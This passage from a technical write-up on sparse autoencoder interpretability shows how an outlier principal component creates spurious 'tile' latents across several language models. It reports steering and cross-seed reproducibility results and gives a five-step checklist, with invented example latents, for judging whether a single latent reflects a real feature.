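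The same experiment suggests that whitening's gains with a single latent don't come simply from reducing PC1. With one latent, bypass changed accuracy by −0.1 points in Pythia-160M and −0.7 in Gemma-2-2B, the two models where whitening had raised it. This evidence is weak because the bypass and whitening tests used different layers, tasks and dictionary sizes.

The benefit is clearest in steering. Delisle and Tan used sentences in which the subject determines whether "is" or "are" should follow. They chose five of the top 50 latents and replaced those latents' values with values from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or vice versa. They counted a success only if this switched the model's preferred verb and if copying values from a sentence with a different non-subject noun left the preference unchanged.

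| Model | Standard ranking | Filter | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

In three of the four affected models, success rose from 0% to between 2% and 38%. The filter did about as well as bypass, so the standard SAEs already contained useful latents that the standard ranking had missed. Nearly all of the effect came from one latent. With the filter, editing one latent in Pythia-1.4B gave 31.8% success, compared with 31.9% for editing five. Doubling the size of the edit raised success to 49% in GPT-2 and 73% in Pythia-1.4B, while latents from the standard ranking still had no effect.

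The benefit depends on the task. When Delisle and Tan tried to change which person a model named as the recipient of an object, neither method raised success above 4% in any model except GPT-2, where success reached about 12%.

### Most disagreement between seeds remains

Runs share 44% to 68% of their latents across the whole dictionary, with or without PC1. In GPT-2, about 1,580 of the 2,962 live latents have no match in another run, but the filter identifies only 67 latents as aligned with PC1. Even if all 67 became reproducible, sharing would rise by only about two percentage points. Most of the disagreement between runs must have other causes, such as a dictionary too small to hold every feature or correlated features that each run mixes differently.

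Qwen is a partial exception, with a rise from 48% to 61%. In the vision model DINOv2-base, removing PC1 lowered dictionary-wide sharing from 29% to 17%. Bypass corrects the top of the ranking, but it can't be expected to make SAEs reproducible in general.

### Reading a single latent

If a latent has a plausible description and a high importance score, five checks can show how much an outlier has contributed to it.

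1. **Measure the activations.** Collect about 50,000, prepared exactly as the SAE receives them, and compute PC1's share w₁ with and without first and special tokens. A low w₁ makes tiles an unlikely explanation, while a high one (0.93 or more in the affected models) makes the importance score unreliable. Also compute γ, the length of the mean relative to the spread, after applying LayerNorm to each token as Simon and colleagues do. If γ is high and nobody centred the data, a latent that is active on nearly every token may simply point along the mean.
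2. **Compute the alignment with PC1**, (d·v)², where d is the latent's unit decoder direction. Below 0.01, the latent is probably not a tile. Between 0.01 and 0.6 it may be one, and above 0.6 it represents PC1 fairly directly. Compare d with the mean as well, because the two directions can nearly coincide. In Pythia-1.4B their cosine is 0.95.
3. **Count when it is active.** If nearly all its activations fall on first tokens, the latent tracks position, whatever words those texts begin with. If it is active on more than 10% of tokens, simple explanations such as position in the sentence or part of speech deserve a test before anything more elaborate.
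4. **Look for an opposed partner.** If another latent has nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, treat the two as one signed quantity: describe them together and ablate them together.
5. **Match it across seeds.** Look for a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in an SAE from another seed, training one if necessary. For a latent aligned with PC1, remove PC1 from both directions and compare again, since PC1 alone can produce a match. A match shows that the latent isn't an accident of the seed. Without one, the latent could be such an accident or a real feature that the other dictionary left out.

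Here are three invented latents from a TopK SAE for GPT-2, where w₁ is 97% with first tokens and 4% without them:

| Check | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with PC1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Active on | 1.4% of tokens | 0.3% of tokens | 31% of tokens |
| Activations that fall on first tokens | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| Opposed partner | No | No | Yes |
| Best match in another seed | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

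Latent A is almost certainly a tile. Even if its strongest examples all begin with names, "names" would be a poor description, because another seed would divide the same signal differently. Latent B passes every check, so an outlier probably doesn't explain it. It is a good candidate for a feature, but the runs could still share a mixture that lowers the loss. Its description therefore needs to be tested on new text and with an intervention.

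Latent C is half of a signed quantity and may have no fixed meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found dense pairs of latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that seemed to follow whichever topics a text contained. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another text the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Steering along such pairs often moved the model's continuation towards the topic that the latent had marked in that text. A language model judged 2–5% of the steering results unclear when it saw examples from the same text, but 53–80% when the examples came from elsewhere. A list of a latent's strongest examples from many texts would not show this role.

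None of these checks shows that a latent is unimportant. Removing PC1 from the residual stream raises GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73 nats and Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.60 to 4.61, although PC1 carries little information about a text's topic or sentiment. A tile like latent A helps reconstruct that direction. To measure its causal role, one should remove all the aligned latents together and separate the part along PC1 from the rest. In Llama, removing only the PC1 part of 935 such latents raised the loss by 2.1 nats, while removing only the rest raised it by 0.6.
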